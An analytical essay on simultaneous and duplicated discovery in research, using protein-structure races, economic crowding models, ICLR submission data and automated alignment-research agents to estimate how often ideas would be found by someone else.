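The person who raised the objection also described persuasive evidence. Every member of a small research community might say that none of them had been close, but they might only be polite, or unaware of what their own students were about to do. Better evidence would be a mathematical proof that disappeared when its author died, turned up in an antique shop 40 years later, and was immediately recognised as a major advance. Nobody could have read it in the meantime, and its reception would show that mathematicians still wanted the result.

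At a rediscovery rate of 2.5% a year, a lost proof has a 37% chance of still being new after 40 years. At 10% a year, the chance is only about 2%. Historians could therefore tell the two rates apart using a few dozen lost manuscripts, but only if they also counted the ones whose contents other people had since discovered. Those manuscripts may go unreported because they attract less attention than ones that are still new.

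## Why researchers crowd onto some ideas and leave others

Rediscovery rates can vary between ideas in the same field. If most researchers work on the same few obvious ideas, those ideas may have several discoverers each while the rest have hardly any. This crowding onto the ideas that look most promising in advance can therefore produce many multiple discoveries even when researchers miss most of the field's good ideas.

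Suppose a field has 100 good ideas. Twenty are obvious, and each attracts three discoverers on average. The other 80 are unobvious and attract an average of 0.1 each. If chance decides how many discoverers each idea gets, as in Price's orchard, the field can expect these results:

| | Ideas | Found once | Found more than once | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 20 | 3.0 | 16.0 | 1.0 |
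| Unobvious | 80 | 7.2 | 0.4 | 72.4 |
| All | 100 | 10.2 | 16.4 | 73.4 |

The field finds about 27 good ideas and leaves 73 unfound, yet 62% of the ideas it finds are multiples. About 58 of the 68 discoverers find something that somebody else also finds.

A list of this field's multiples would mislead a historian, because almost all of them come from the 20 obvious ideas. A historian who fitted a simple Poisson distribution to the number of ideas found two or three times would estimate that only 6% of ideas went unfound.

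If the same 68 discoverers spread themselves evenly over all 100 ideas, they would find about 49 of them, far more than when they crowd onto the obvious ones, and only 30% of the discoveries would be multiples. This assumes that unobvious ideas take no more work than obvious ones once chosen, which may be too generous. But one more person who reaches an obvious idea has only a 5% chance of being the first to find it, compared with 90% for an unobvious one. Even if unobvious ideas took ten times as much work, the field would find more by moving a few people to them.

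### Promise and competition in the protein data

To test whether promising projects attract competition, researchers need a measure of promise that does not depend on how the work turned out. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, built one for protein structures. They predicted how heavily other papers would cite each structure in its first three years from facts a scientist could have known before starting, such as the type of protein, the organism it comes from and the number of earlier papers about it. They then looked for races, in which the losing team had already deposited its structure when the winner's became public.

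More than 10% of the most promising proteins were in races, compared with less than 6% of the least promising. A protein at the 90th percentile of promise was 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race than one at the 10th, an increase of more than 60%. Promising proteins also attracted slightly larger teams.

About 7% of the structures in this sample were in races, well above the 2.9% given earlier for the same archive. Hill and Stein kept only the first structure solved for each protein, and researchers can't race to be first once a protein has been solved. The rate for new structures is therefore probably above the 1% to 5% range suggested for ordinary papers.

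A protein's promise probably affects competition more than these figures suggest. They leave out teams that gave up before depositing anything, which should happen most often when there are many rivals. The measure of promise is also rough, which blurs the difference between promising and unpromising proteins.

Clancy reports some larger differences, which come from earlier versions of this research. The most popular group of similar proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group, but that is an extreme case, and submissions include later work on proteins whose structure was already known. Papers on proteins with more than one independent discovery received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. Those citations came after publication, so they cannot show what scientists expected when they chose their projects.

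In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein asked researchers in several fields about a project and randomly varied how promising it appeared. The researchers expected more competition for the more promising versions, so the belief that good projects attract rivals is not limited to structural biology.

Patents offer weaker evidence for the same pattern. Clancy reports that Cotropia and Schwartz found valuable patents more likely to block later applications. They judged a patent's value by how often other patents cited it, whether its owner kept paying to renew it, and whether it ended up in court. Valuable inventions may well attract more inventors, but they also attract more imitators, and examiners may find a well-known patent more easily than an obscure one.

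### Why too many people join a race

Economists often attribute badly directed research to a gap between what an invention earns its inventor and what it is worth to everyone else. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) assume in *On the Direction of Innovation* that the two are equal, but researchers in their model still crowd onto the problems with the highest returns.

Suppose two researchers each choose between two problems, one worth 3 and the other worth 2, and each has an independent 40% chance of solving whichever problem they choose. If they split up, the expected value of their work is 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 2, or 2.0. If both take the more valuable problem, the chance that at least one solves it is 64%, so the expected value is lower, at 0.64 × 3, or 1.92.

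But the researcher on the less valuable problem expects only 0.8. Switching would give that researcher an even chance of winning the race and an expected reward of half of 1.92, or 0.96. So both end up on the same problem. The switch adds only 0.72 to the expected value of work on that problem, and the other 0.24 of the newcomer's expected reward comes out of the first researcher's share.

When there are many researchers, they keep joining a problem until the average reward per person is the same as on other problems. The best arrangement would instead equalise how much one more researcher adds to each problem. That amount is less than the average because others would have achieved some of that researcher's successes anyway.

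The field of 100 ideas shows how much what suits individual researchers can differ from what is best for the field. Suppose that people who discover the same idea share the credit equally and that every idea takes the same amount of work. If the obvious ideas were worth about three times as much as the unobvious ones, researchers would be content with an average of three people on each obvious idea and 0.1 on each unobvious one. For that split to be best for the field, the obvious ideas would have to be worth about 18 times as much.

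Hopenhayn and Squintani also work out how the number of researchers on a problem should depend on its value. Let z be the value of the problem, z₀ the value of the least valuable problem that anyone works on, λ the rate at which one researcher solves a problem, and r the discount rate, which measures how much less a later solution is worth. When researchers choose for themselves, the number on each problem is

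(r/λ) × (z/z₀ − 1)

In the best allocation, it is

(r/λ) × (√(z/z₀) − 1)

where z₀ is lower than before. Because of the square root, extra value should draw in extra people much more slowly than it does. The lower z₀ means that some problems are worth working on but have nobody on them when researchers choose for themselves.

A valuable problem that nobody solves this year will still be valuable next year, so a planner would be in less of a hurry to put everyone on it. But an individual researcher has little reason to wait, since somebody else may solve it first, and this makes the crowding worse. When one team solves the problem, everyone else working on it has to start again on a different problem.

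The model is better evidence that crowding happens than of how much value it loses, because estimates of the loss vary widely. In one rough calculation, where researchers never move to a second problem, the best allocation produces at most about 20% more value than free choice. In another, where new problems keep arriving, moving between them is costly, and the values of solutions follow estimates from patents, free choice achieves only about 28% of the best possible value.

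There are exceptions. If researchers could switch problems freely and never duplicated one another's work, they could all work on the most valuable problem first and then move to the next without any loss. A valuable problem can also attract too few people if it is very difficult. In the model, researchers are drawn to problems with a high expected return for the effort, which include minor problems that are easy to solve, so a crowded topic need not be especially important. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, likewise find that firms race towards easy projects of lower value.

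### What coming second costs

In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, splitting the reward equally with scientists who come second does not reduce crowding. A researcher who joins a race with one equal rival expects half the reward whether the winner takes everything or the two divide it equally.

In structural biology, a paper that loses a race to publish receives only about a fifth fewer citations than the winning paper. If the penalty for being second is this small, scientists have less reason to avoid popular problems, so giving losers even more credit could increase crowding, even if it made races less harsh.

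Structural biologists overestimate both how likely they are to be scooped and how much it would harm them. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, surveyed 822 of them, who put the chance of being scooped between submitting a paper and publishing it at 27%, when the actual chance was about 3%. They expected to lose 59% of their citations if scooped, nearly three times the real loss. These beliefs should push researchers towards less crowded topics, yet promising proteins still attract more competitors. Perhaps the rewards of working on those proteins outweigh the fear of being scooped, or perhaps researchers expect to be scooped whatever they work on.

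Little-known laboratories have more reason than well-known ones to avoid a crowded problem. When a laboratory with a high reputation beat a relatively unknown one, it received 65% of the pair's citations, but the unknown laboratory received only 46% when it won.

### When a second team is worth having

Merton pointed out that duplication also has advantages, because a second team may succeed if the first one fails, and can confirm the first team's result if it succeeds.

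The value of the insurance depends on how hard the problem is. Suppose two researchers each have an independent chance p of success. The second should join the first on the more valuable problem only if that problem is worth at least 1/(1 − p) times as much as the alternative, but will want to join once it is worth 1/(1 − p/2) times as much.

| One researcher's chance of success | Both choose the better problem if it is worth at least | Both should choose it if it is worth at least |
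|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 times the other | 1.05 times the other |
| 40% | 1.25 times | 1.67 times |
| 90% | 1.82 times | 10 times |

For a very hard problem, the two thresholds are almost the same, so researchers who follow their own interests will do roughly what is best for the field. The waste is greatest on problems that one researcher would probably have solved alone. But even a hard problem can become crowded. If 60 teams each have a 5% chance of solving it, at least one will succeed about 95% of the time, so another team would add very little.

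To serve as insurance, the teams must also fail for different reasons. Ten teams that use the same method on the same data may all fail together, so they may provide little more protection than one team would.

The case for checking is mixed in structural biology, because some of the benefit of a second team is repairing damage that the race itself caused. Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* compares protein structures at the 90th percentile of promise with those at the 10th. Teams finished the promising structures more than two months sooner, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. Later structures of the same proteins recovered most of the lost quality, but improving a structure usually means running a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that researchers have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 improving structures that earlier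 teams had rushed.

Promising proteins might be harder to solve well, which could also explain why their structures are lower in quality. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, whose government-funded scientists aim to solve a wide variety of structures and care less about publishing first. As proteins became more promising, quality fell less in these groups than among other scientists, which suggests that competition causes at least part of the decline.

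Researchers who lose a race early can still change their project enough to add something new, but with a substantial delay. Teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a protein structure when a rival's came out took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams that learned of the rival later. The teams that learned earlier also tended to add further structures to their papers and to write more about what the protein does.

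### Topics that few people work on

Showing that researchers neglect a topic is easier than showing that the topic is promising. Membrane proteins, which sit in the outer layer of cells, make up nearly 25% of all proteins and an even larger share of drug targets. According to Hill and Stein, they account for only 1.5% of the structures in the Protein Data Bank. These figures alone can't establish that structural biologists overlooked an opportunity. Scientists knew that the structures would be valuable but mostly could not get them, because membrane proteins do not dissolve in water, which makes them very hard to purify and crystallize.

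A neglected topic can therefore be a poor choice for someone who has only the usual tools. It becomes a much better choice when the obstacle goes away, but people who left years ago may be slow to notice.

The structural genomics groups are a better example of work that would not get done for ordinary rewards. They try to cover the range of protein shapes, partly to make related structures easier for other scientists to solve. Only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal article, compared with more than 80% of other groups' structures, so a university scientist who needs publications would have little reason to choose such targets. We cannot judge from the low publication rate whether the structures were worth solving, because much of their value would appear in other people's work.

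These groups had a catalogue of what nobody had yet done, which most fields lack. A funder can pay someone to determine the structure of a known protein if nobody has done so. Bryan and Lemus conclude that correcting the direction of research requires policies that take account of inventions that somebody could have made but nobody did. A funder therefore needs to know something about these nulltons. Patents and prizes reward only the discoveries that people make, so they may not correct the direction of research.

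### Importance that nobody can see in advance

Researchers often can't tell in advance which ideas will matter most, so they sometimes crowd onto less important ones. Crowding would do limited harm if they always chose the most important ideas.

In early 2020, any biologist could see that the structure of the coronavirus spike protein would matter. The first paper to describe it received more than 10,000 citations in five years. If the team behind it had failed, another would very probably have solved the structure soon. By contrast, other inventors had no reason to look for safety glass until cars became common.

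Clancy distinguishes ideas that look important in advance from ideas whose importance is clear only in retrospect. He thinks the first kind have many potential discoverers, so losing one of those people does little harm. The second kind can also have large effects, but few people are looking for them, so if one scientist gives up, it may be a very long time before anyone else makes the discovery.

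Suppose 100 undiscovered ideas are all important. Half look important in advance, and each of these has a 10% chance of being discovered each year. The other half look ordinary, and each has a 1% chance. After 20 years, about 6 of the first group and 41 of the second would still be undiscovered, so nearly nine in ten of the remaining ideas would be ones that had looked ordinary.

The size of the second group in real fields is unknown, but the protein data suggest it is not small. Hill and Stein's measure of promise uses detailed information about each protein, yet it explains only about 18% of the variation in how papers later ranked by citations. Scientists know things the measure leaves out, and citations also depend on the quality of the work and the journal that publishes it. Even so, many structures probably turned out much more or less important than people had expected.

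The same data could test Clancy's distinction directly, by showing how often two teams raced to solve structures that looked unpromising but later became highly cited. If visible promise is what attracts rivals, these structures should have been in races about as rarely as other unpromising ones, which is less than 6% of the time. A much higher rate would mean that scientists had recognised their importance through signs that the measure did not capture.

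If Clancy is right, ideas that look ordinary beforehand depend more on researchers whose knowledge, beliefs or interests differ from those of their colleagues. Someone with an unusual combination of skills may see promise in a topic that looks unrewarding to everyone else and be willing to work on it even when the expected credit is small.

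## Simultaneous discovery in machine learning and alignment research

Machine learning has nearly all the conditions that should lead researchers to the same ideas. Thousands of people test their methods on the same public benchmarks, start from the same freely available models and read the same preprints within days. Alignment researchers share most of these tools and habits. Multiple discoveries should therefore be common in both fields, but because news travels so fast, it is hard to tell whether two teams worked independently.

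### What the field calls concurrent work

Machine learning researchers call a paper concurrent work if it has the same idea as theirs and appeared too close in time to have influenced them. In its 2026 reviewer guide, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main conferences, treats papers as contemporaneous if they came out within the last two months. Full papers were due on 24 September 2025, so authors did not have to compare their work with anything published on or after 24 July. They also did not have to compare it with papers available only on arXiv, where much of the field posts its preprints.

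The rule spares authors an unfair demand, but it is a poor test of independence. A team could read a preprint in January, borrow its idea and submit a paper in September without having to compare its work with the preprint. The rule would not cover two teams that began work on the same day if one published four months before the other.

*ShadowMiner v1* (October 2026) and *IdeaTaste* (November 2026) come close to being a multiple. Both test whether language models have the same research ideas as people by giving a model only literature from before 2026 and comparing its ideas with papers from 2026. If neither team knew of the other's work, the experimental design is a doublet. The short gap between the papers makes such independence plausible but does not prove it.

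*ShadowMiner v1* counts how many of the machine's hypotheses later appeared in a paper, while *IdeaTaste* scores which parts of a proposal match. Their results support different conclusions, and neither result would have made the other unnecessary, so they count as two separate discoveries, or singletons.

### An attempt to count pairs at one conference

Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, looked for simultaneous discoveries among papers submitted to ICLR from 2017 to 2025. The search used the method that Kim and colleagues had tried on physics, which gives each paper a vector representing the later work that draws on it. Of the 36,113 submissions, 22,302 had a usable vector. Huang looked for papers from the same year with very similar vectors and then filtered the results:

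| Stage | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Same year, very similar vectors | 483,809 |
| No author in common | 482,850 |
| Each paper has at least three citations from other ICLR papers | 334 |
| Both papers belong to a recognised topic | 162 |
| Both papers belong to the same topic | 4 |

Huang concludes that simultaneous discoveries are an order of magnitude rarer in artificial intelligence than in physics. The data do not support this, because the search may have missed them.

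Most of the original pairs were coincidental matches. One of the two most similar pairs, for example, paired a paper on representing networks with one on least-squares regression. Even the 162 pairs that survived the filters look much like random ones. Given the topic sizes Huang reports, two papers picked at random from the recognised topics would share a topic at least 2% of the time, so 162 random pairs should include about three that share a topic, compared with the four that the search found.

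One of those four, a pair of robotics papers from 2023, also passed a citation-based check, and Huang calls it the first confirmed simultaneous discovery at ICLR. Judging by their titles, one paper is about learning the lengths that matter when a robot fits objects together and the other is a benchmark for safe manipulation with robot hands, so it is hard to see how either could have replaced the other.

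The check requires that neither paper cites the other and that at least a fifth of the later papers citing the less-cited one also cite the other. If the less-cited paper has only three to five citations, one later paper that cites both is enough to meet the second requirement.

The first part of Huang's check undermines the comparison with physics. Kim and colleagues confirmed their independent discoveries by finding authors who acknowledged a rival. In November 1974, for instance, teams led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting announced the same new particle on the same day. Their papers appeared in the same journal issue and cite each other. Huang's check would reject this pair. It would also reject any pair of machine learning papers in which one cites the other as concurrent work, even though these pairs are the easiest to confirm.

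The rate also depends heavily on whether one counts pairs or papers. Of the 483,809 original pairs, 975 (0.20%) passed the citation check. But the original pairs came from only 22,302 papers, so the average paper appears in about 43 pairs. Even if every paper had exactly one true twin, only 2.3% of the pairs would be real. Counted by paper, the 975 pairs could involve as many as 1,950 papers, or nearly 9% of the total. The check is so loose that this figure is no better an estimate than the 0.20%, but both come from the same data that supposedly show simultaneous discovery to be rare.

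The search also covered only citations between ICLR papers, so it excluded pairs in which one team submitted to ICLR and its rival submitted to a different conference.

### A sample that would give a rate

The conference's deadline offers a better way to count simultaneous discoveries. Everybody has to submit by the same day, so if two submissions contain the same idea and neither team posted a preprint, neither can have read the other's paper. The set of submissions resembles the confidential archive of protein structures, except that it covers new ideas as well as known targets.

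ICLR (2026) reports 19,525 valid submissions to the 2026 conference. Someone could draw 500 at random and use software to find the ten submissions most similar to each. Specialists who could not see the authors' names would then judge whether either paper in a pair would have made the other unnecessary. If they found at least one such pair for 25 of the 500 papers, the estimated rate would be 5%, with a range of about 3% to 7% from sampling error alone.

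The sample would have to include rejected papers and withdrawn papers (authors withdrew 5,042 in 2026). A team may withdraw a paper because somebody else has published the idea. The organisers would also need to ask authors when they began, when they first heard of similar work (including by word of mouth) and whether they had recently dropped a project because of a rival. As in Hagstrom's survey, the answers would reveal projects that left no trace in the literature.

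The start dates would make it possible to turn the share of multiples into a yearly rate. Suppose the sample showed that 10% of ideas had concurrent work within six months. By the conversion formula given earlier, the rediscovery rate would be about 21% a year. An idea that its first finder dropped would wait a little under five years on average, and 12% of such ideas would still be unfound after ten years. This is much faster than the average wait of 40 years implied by a share of 2.5% over one year. (The 10% is an illustration and does not come from any count.)

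At a rediscovery rate of 21% a year, the share of multiples depends strongly on how quickly rivals hear the news and stop:

| Time from the first team's start until rivals stop | Share of ideas with a second discoverer |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 3% |
| 6 months | 10% |
| 1 year | 19% |
| 2 years | 34% |

Huang attributes the low count at ICLR mainly to preprints, which reach other researchers well before the conference deadline and so turn would-be parallel discoveries into a series of papers that cite one another. If this is right, a low share of multiples is weak evidence of how much later someone else would have made the same discovery.

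### An idea that waited for years

Ideas in machine learning can appear long after their ingredients become available. One example is the method that Kim and colleagues used to find simultaneous discoveries. Its ingredients are the disruption index, which dates from 2017, and node2vec, a 2016 technique that turns each point in a network into a vector by taking random walks through the network and learning which points tend to occur near each other.

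Kim and colleagues explain that their method is equivalent to running node2vec on chains of citations, except that the model uses context from only one direction along the chain. This gives each paper separate vectors for earlier and later work, and the difference between them measures how far the paper changed the direction of research. All the components of this method were available by the end of 2017, but the paper is dated February 2025.

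A delay of seven years or more is weak evidence about the rate of discovery. About one in five ideas would wait that long if each had a 21% chance of discovery per year, and more than four in five would if the chance were 2.5%. It is also not certain that anyone wanted the idea in 2017. Most of the criticisms of the disruption index that Kim and colleagues cite date from 2021 or later, and researchers had less reason to look for a replacement before they knew that the original had serious faults.

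### Why machine learning may differ from other sciences

The number of researchers has grown enormously. ICLR received 489 submissions in 2017 and about forty times as many in 2026. *Position* (2024), a paper in favour of publishing negative results, cites an estimate of more than 4,000 papers a month on artificial intelligence in 2023, with the number doubling roughly every 23 months. The library behind *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026), a tool for finding promising papers, gained 148,150 submissions in the 13 months to October 2026, or about 11,400 a month. The library does not cover the whole field, so the two monthly figures give only a rough idea of the growth.

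Adding researchers makes rediscovery quicker only if the number of researchers grows faster than the number of ideas worth trying, which nobody has measured. If both grew fortyfold, each idea would have as many potential discoverers as before.

Shared benchmarks probably concentrate effort, because they make it obvious which scores need improving. Huang suggests that papers often look alike for this reason, and treats the resemblance as convergence on an earlier paper rather than as independent discovery. But papers can converge on an earlier paper and still be independent discoveries. If two teams read the same benchmark paper and then separately find the same way to raise the score, they have made a multiple discovery, just as Darwin and Wallace did after both had read Malthus.

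Reviewers may add to the crowding by rewarding fashionable topics. Huang compared reviewers' scores with a measure of how far each paper later redirected research. Papers on vision transformers and text-to-video generation received higher scores than their later influence seemed to justify, while papers on safe reinforcement learning, a topic close to alignment, received lower ones. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only 59 papers on safe reinforcement learning and the measure undervalues work that extends an existing line of research. For example, it places a prize-winning 2021 paper on image-generating models in the bottom 27% of all papers. Fashionable topics may contain a lot of work that extends existing research, so the measure may understate their influence.

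A count of published papers also misses most failures. *Position* argues that duplication does little harm when an idea works, since the worst outcome is two similar papers at about the same time. Failures are different because researchers seldom publish them, and the paper compares the field to a learning program that never receives negative feedback. Ten teams could try the same idea, find that it does not work, and leave no record of having tried it. Much more work in machine learning could therefore be duplicated than appears in published papers.

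Some duplicates also disappear after submission. Huang reports that 71.2% of the 24,900 rejected ICLR papers never appeared on arXiv or in any other indexed venue. This is hard to reconcile with another figure in the same paper. Huang matched 27,843 submissions to records in Semantic Scholar, a database of papers. ICLR had accepted only 11,213 papers, so the matches must include at least 16,630 rejected ones, two-thirds of all rejections. The database may hold records taken from the conference's own website, which would explain the difference, but the true share of papers that disappear remains unclear. Many authors also change a paper's title before resubmitting it, and a search by title can miss those papers.

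Companies do a great deal of machine learning research and keep some of it private. A census of papers therefore misses multiples in which one of the discoveries stayed inside a company. But a secret result doesn't discourage others from looking for it, so companies' unpublished ideas could be as informative as Cavendish's unread notebooks. If a company released a dated list of the ideas it had kept private, outsiders could check how many had since appeared elsewhere and how long each had taken. This would measure the rediscovery rate directly, at least for the kind of idea that companies have.

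### Testing the rate with machine-made hypotheses

To study what happens when a discoverer drops an idea, researchers have a language model write down a hypothesis. They then do nothing with it and wait to see whether someone else publishes the same idea.

*ShadowMiner v1* comes close to this experiment. It describes a system that proposes research problems and hypotheses using only literature published before 1 January 2026. For each of 103 hypotheses, the study retrieved up to six later papers and used OpenAI's language model o3 to check whether any of the top five matched, taking the majority of three votes on each paper. By this standard, 40 of the 103 hypotheses, or 39%, appeared in a later paper.

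That would be a very high rate, equivalent to about 65% a year and an average wait of a year and a half if the later papers covered nine months. But several things inflate it. Some of the matching papers were already public before January 2026 and were counted as later because the databases record different kinds of publication date. o3 also had five chances to find a match for each hypothesis, so if it wrongly accepted one unrelated paper in twenty, 23% of hypotheses would have a false match. Taking three votes from the same model does not remove an error that it makes every time.

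As a control, the same judge could compare each hypothesis with five papers from a year before anyone could reasonably have had the idea, or with papers that answer a neighbouring question. The share of matches in the control would show how much to subtract from the 39%.

The rate also varied from 17% in one topic to 67% in another. *ShadowMiner v1* takes this as a sign that hypotheses on the same topic tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the overall figure less certain than the sample size suggests. Such variation would also be expected if some topics were much more crowded than others.

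*IdeaTaste* found less agreement between machines and people. It divides each proposal into parts, including the problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and scores how much of the proposal an existing paper already contains. In a test on automated research with the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the proposed problems and motivations were fairly close to those in human papers, but most of the approaches and plans matched neither the papers people published in 2026 nor the earlier literature.

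Human papers were many times more likely than the machine's proposals to reuse an approach or plan from earlier work. *IdeaTaste* warns against concluding from this that the machine was more original. A proposal can differ from everything in the literature because it is new or because it is an odd choice that no competent researcher would make.

The two studies are compatible if a language model predicts well which questions researchers will ask next but predicts poorly how they will answer them. A hypothesis stated as a prediction can match a later paper regardless of the method that paper uses. A match between a language model's ideas and a field's is therefore better evidence that a *problem* is obvious than that a particular solution is.

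Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, make the much stronger claim that researchers search through a shared landscape of ideas, and that measuring it can predict which papers will appear as twins. Their evidence for twins includes the work of Kim and colleagues. But that method depends on how later papers cited the two discoveries, so it can recognise twins only after others have used both. A real prediction would use only papers from before a given date to identify the discovery that two unconnected teams were about to make.

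Guilbeault and colleagues also describe generative AI as a new influence that coordinates human culture. If thousands of researchers ask the same few models which problem to take up, they may choose more similar projects than they would alone. The field would then produce more multiples and cover fewer ideas, even if ideas were as hard to find as before.

### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether machines settle on the same alignment ideas. Chen, Wen and Kirchner built automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that propose and test ways of training a model to behave better. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic, where two of the three authors worked or held fellowships.

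The team chose ten known failures, such as sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, proposed a method, wrote it up as a short paper and trained a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the model on several benchmarks, and the result went to a forum that all five agents could read.

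The agents proposed 1,601 methods across all ten failures, and the methods for each failure were strikingly similar. For sycophancy, 98% used self-distillation, which trains the model on better answers that it produced itself. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. Chen and colleagues attribute this similarity to the dominant literature on each failure.

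They also measured variety over time. They sorted the methods for each failure into between seven and ten families and calculated the Shannon entropy of each group of 41 successive methods. If pᵢ is the share of methods in family i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The Shannon entropy H is zero when all the methods belong to one family and reaches its maximum, log₂ n, when all n families are equally common. Dividing H by this maximum gives a score from 0 to 1 called evenness. Evenness stayed near 0.5 on average and drifted slightly downwards. With nine families, the score would be 0.5 if the agents used three of them equally often and never used the other six.

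As with the steam turbines, the methods look more similar the more broadly they are described. In the main sycophancy run, 74% of the methods also used activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adjusting the numbers inside it while it runs. Including this in the description would split the 98% into at least two groups.

The agents did not converge independently. They ran on the same model, read the same survey and saw one another's results, and Chen and colleagues built the forum so that agents would extend each other's work. Five agents that used the same method are therefore more like one laboratory than five separate discoverers.

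Chen and colleagues ran the sycophancy test once without the forum. The best method closed 17.1% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 23.3% with the forum, but repeated runs of the same setup varied by more than this difference. Repeating the test without the forum many times and comparing the isolated agents' proposals would show how much of the similarity comes from copying. Any similarity that remained would have to come from the model, the literature or the problem itself.

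Some of this convergence probably comes from the problem itself. In further runs on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues limited the agents to plain supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. The best methods closed 4.5% or 6.0% of the gap, depending on what data the agents could use. Allowing one form of self-distillation as well raised this to 18.7%, and removing all restrictions raised it to 26.4%. So the agents had converged on self-distillation at least partly because it worked. On jailbreaks and on hiding uncertainty, they started with supervised fine-tuning and moved to preference optimisation once it scored better.

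Crowding still seems to have had a downside. Chen and colleagues ran two more searches in which an agent could go ahead only if a language model rated its method as novel enough. This raised the winning method's novelty score, out of 100, from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The new winners did at least as well on the benchmarks. In a separate test, an AI auditor held short, open-ended conversations with the trained models. The novel method did much better than the usual one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

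The power-seeking result is a small example of a nullton. A good method was within the agents' reach, but the ordinary search missed it because nearly every attempt used one family of methods. Missed ideas are rarely visible, but here a rule against the obvious choices was enough to reveal one. This was a single run, so luck may explain part of the difference.

Experienced researchers' ideas were no more varied by this measure. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average. The same language model judge rated the novelty of these ideas at 36 for sycophancy and 41 for power seeking, slightly below the agents' usual methods. The model may rate novelty differently from an expert, so the small gap is weak evidence that the human ideas were less novel. Starting the agents from the human ideas did not improve their results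 either, even when each of the five agents began from a different idea.

Those 30 proposals could show more directly how often alignment researchers independently have the same idea when they face the same problem. Several researchers thought about the same failure, and each had to submit a concept of their own, so specialists could check how many of them had proposed the same thing. The proposals cover seven failures, which leaves only about 50 pairs to compare if the ideas are spread evenly, but such measurements are rare.

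*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) found that agents can duplicate work even when they share results. In a programming task, four agents shared their notes and finished attempts while rewriting a piece of software in a lower-level language. Two started from the same version and added the same feature, because neither could see the other's attempt when it began. One recorded the overlap in the shared notes, and the other filed its result as an independent confirmation, then posted a note claiming its next direction. The two overlapped again because the note was not read in time.

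Human researchers have the same difficulty with preprints, which describe finished projects but not new ones. Even if teams published as soon as they finished, a second team could unknowingly start the same project while the first was still working on it. In machine learning, where a project may take a few months, there is plenty of time for this to happen.

Automated researchers could narrow that window and make popular problems more crowded. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid their human researchers. But the agents need a score to optimize, so they can't work on a failure that nobody has yet turned into a benchmark, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The same limit applies to research whose results are hard to judge. Cheap automated search is therefore likely to increase duplication first on the alignment problems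 that are easiest to measure, and to have little effect on the others.

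## The chance that an unworked alignment idea is good and new

Suppose an alignment researcher thinks of a way to tell when a language model is hiding what it knows, spends an afternoon searching for earlier work and finds none. There are four possible reasons:

- Nobody has had the idea.
- Somebody tried it and did not publish, perhaps because it failed.
- Somebody published it under another name.
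- Somebody is working on it now.

The idea is new only if nobody has had it, but the other three reasons have different consequences. A paper under another name may make the project unnecessary. An unpublished attempt does not, because nobody can read it, although knowing why the earlier team stopped would help. If somebody is working on the idea now, the two teams are competing without knowing it. This happened with Parisi's conjecture, a formula in probability theory. The mathematician Haggstrom (2014) recalls in *Superintelligence odds and ends V* that two groups announced proofs on the same day. A literature search a month earlier would probably have found neither proof.

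### Building the estimate

An estimate of the chance that the idea is both good and new needs four numbers:

- g is the chance, before any search, that the idea is good, meaning that it would work well enough to repay the effort.
- a is the expected number of earlier attempts if the idea is good.
- b is the expected number of earlier attempts if it is bad.
- d is the chance that the search detects any one attempt.

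An attempt means that somebody had the idea and worked on it, whether or not they published. If attempts are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, as with the apples in Price's orchard.

The chance that no one has attempted a good idea is therefore e^(−a). If no one has, the search will find nothing, so the chance that an idea is good and new and the search finds nothing is g × e^(−a).

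The search can also find nothing because it misses what is there. On average it would detect ad attempts at a good idea and bd attempts at a bad one, so the chance of detecting none is e^(−ad) for a good idea and e^(−bd) for a bad one. Dividing the first result by the total chance of finding nothing gives

P(good and new, given nothing found) = g e^(−a) / (g e^(−ad) + (1 − g) e^(−bd))

Suppose an obvious idea and a less obvious one each have a 10% chance of being good, and a search detects 80% of attempts at either. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the formula behaves.

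| | Obvious idea | Unobvious idea |
|---|---|---|
| Expected attempts if good (a) | 3 | 0.1 |
| Expected attempts if bad (b) | 1 | 0.05 |
| **After a search that finds nothing:** | | |
| Good and new | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| Good, but somebody has already had it | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Bad and new | 80% | 89% |
| Bad, and somebody has already tried it | 18% | 0.9% |

The researcher with the obvious idea is probably right that it is new, but an obvious idea that nobody has tried is very likely to be bad. If it had been good, an average of three people would have tried it, and the search would probably have found at least one of their attempts.

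Even so, finding no earlier work is a better sign than finding some. Before the search, the obvious idea had a 0.5% chance of being both good and new, and an empty search more than doubles that chance. The empty search lowers the chance that the idea is good from 10% to 2.2%, but the chance that it is new if good rises by a larger factor.

### When an empty search counts against quality

The effect on quality is easier to see in odds. The odds that the idea is good, after a search that finds nothing, are the odds before the search multiplied by

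e^(−(a − b)d)

Only the difference between a and b matters here. If good and bad ideas attract the same number of attempts, a search that finds nothing is no evidence about quality, however large that number is. For the unobvious idea the difference is 0.05, so the chance that it is good falls only slightly, from 10% to 9.6%.

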